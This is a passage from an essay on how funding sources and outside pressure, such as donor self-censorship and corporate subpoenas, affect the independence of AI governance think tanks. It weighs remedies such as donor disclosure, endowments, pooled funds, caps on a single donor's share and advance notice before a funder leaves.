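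Nuclear policy resembles AI governance more closely, because much of the research comes from think tanks. Egeland and Pelopidas, in *No such thing as a free donation?*, examined the donors of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks and interviewed nine current or former analysts and four grant managers. All 45 had taken money from companies that make nuclear weapon systems or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. Those governments included every NATO member, so the result is less striking than it sounds.

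In the interviews, direct censorship was rare, though one researcher reported that a think tank had cancelled a project under pressure from its main funder. All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to censoring themselves. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was "the ability to deny opportunities for funding in the future". The interviews show how self-censorship works, but nine analysts are too few to show how common it is, especially since some were recommended by other interviewees.

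Egeland and Pelopidas think the largest effect comes from donors' choice of whom to fund. They left out donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons, whose funding they considered very small by comparison. Those donors would have been the closest match for Coefficient, which promotes a cause rather than selling a product. Self-censorship could easily occur among Coefficient's grantees too, since it requires only a funder with known preferences and applicants who need the money. The findings on corporate grants apply more directly to money from OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia.

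They may also apply to think tanks that work on defence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), for example, received $6.6 million from Pentagon contractors, according to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy.

Ending company funding wouldn't close every gap in AI research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) accuses AI companies of neglecting what happens after release, because only 4% of their papers deal with high-stakes subjects such as misinformation, medical use or legal liability. The share was 6% among academic papers. The difference is so small that the cause is probably something companies and universities share, such as poor access to data on how people use AI or little professional reward for studying it.

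### Pressure from outside

People who don't fund a think tank can also make it more cautious. In 2025, during its court battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing them, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his case. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, objected that OpenAI had also demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Both groups denied that Musk funded them.

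A company has a right to look for evidence in a lawsuit, but responding can be expensive for a small group. If answering a subpoena takes 100 hours of a lawyer's time at $700 an hour, it costs $70,000, about a third of what a think tank spends on a researcher in a year. OpenAI would hardly notice that bill, but it might make a small group hesitate to criticise the company again.

Political attacks on donors can also harm the researchers they fund. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, a movement with close ties to Anthropic's founders. After Anthropic announced its benefit fund, a former White House official, Taylor Budowich, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei compared how bad an adult's death is with how bad an infant's is. A researcher who studies how to inspect AI chips could lose a meeting with an official because of who paid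 for the work, even without having a view on that subject.

### What would make research more independent?

| Remedy | What it could prevent | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing each donor and amount | Hidden conflicts of interest | Self-censorship and choice of topic | Little money, but donors become easier to attack |
| Endowment | Sudden loss of income | Complacency | Very large gift at the start |
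| Pooled fund | Pressure from a single donor | Views that all its members share | Extra staff and slower decisions |
| Public money | Dependence on private fortunes | Pressure from politicians | Paperwork, delay and shifting priorities |
| Cap on one donor's share | Reliance on one funder | Several donors with the same views | A smaller budget |
| Notice and a final grant | Sudden closures | Influence while the grants last | Less freedom for the funder |

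Disclosure is the easiest of these, but many American think tanks don't do it. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* reports that 18 of the top 50 reveal nothing about their funders. Responsible Statecraft's *US think tanks are the world's least transparent* cites a survey of 335 think tanks worldwide, in which 35% of those in North America disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67% in Asia. The think tanks supplied the answers themselves, and those with something to hide may not have replied.

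Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* proposes that Congress require non-profits that try to influence policy to name every corporate or government donor that gives more than $10,000. The rule would cover gifts from Nvidia or a defence ministry, but not from the private foundations and wealthy individuals who provide most of the money for AI governance. It wouldn't reveal any of LawAI's donors, for example, unless they were companies or governments.

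On Think Tanks accepts that think tanks in authoritarian countries may have good reasons to hide their donors, because governments can use the courts against them. It says most North American think tanks have no such excuse, but the subpoenas suggest that this claim is a little too strong. A reasonable compromise would be to publish all large gifts, as Epoch does for those above $70,000, and keep small donors' names private.

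Endowments protect researchers better but cost far more. If it spent 5% of its endowment a year, GovAI would need $238 million to cover its 2025 spending, and LawAI would need $102 million. If the donor paid in Anthropic shares, the think tank would have to sell them quickly or become part-owner of a company it studies. An endowed institute can also keep producing work that nobody reads, because it doesn't have to persuade anyone to pay for it.

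Pooled funds such as the European AI & Society Fund put staff between the donor and the researcher, and grantees can survive if one of that fund's 14 foundations leaves. Transparify's *Think Tank Funding* (2014) lists a complaint that government-funded think tanks "preach the virtues of the public sector" while nobody questions their independence. Governments can also leave a field abruptly, as with the planned closure of the National Science Foundation's social science directorate.

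A strict cap on any one donor's share of a think tank's income could do more harm than good. Suppose a think tank receives $6 million from Coefficient and $2 million from others. If no donor may provide more than a third of its income, it can accept only $1 million from Coefficient, and its budget falls from $8 million to $3 million. It would depend less on Coefficient, but it would have to dismiss most of its researchers. SFF's matching pledges are less disruptive because they reward a think tank for finding other donors without making it give up existing funding.

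Advance notice of a funder's departure would be easier to arrange. A funder that supplies more than, say, 30% of a think tank's income could promise 18 months' warning and a final grant before it leaves. If it gives the think tank $3 million a year, 18 months of support would cost $4.5 million. With that promise, a researcher at the think tank could publish something the funder disliked and still have time to look for another donor.
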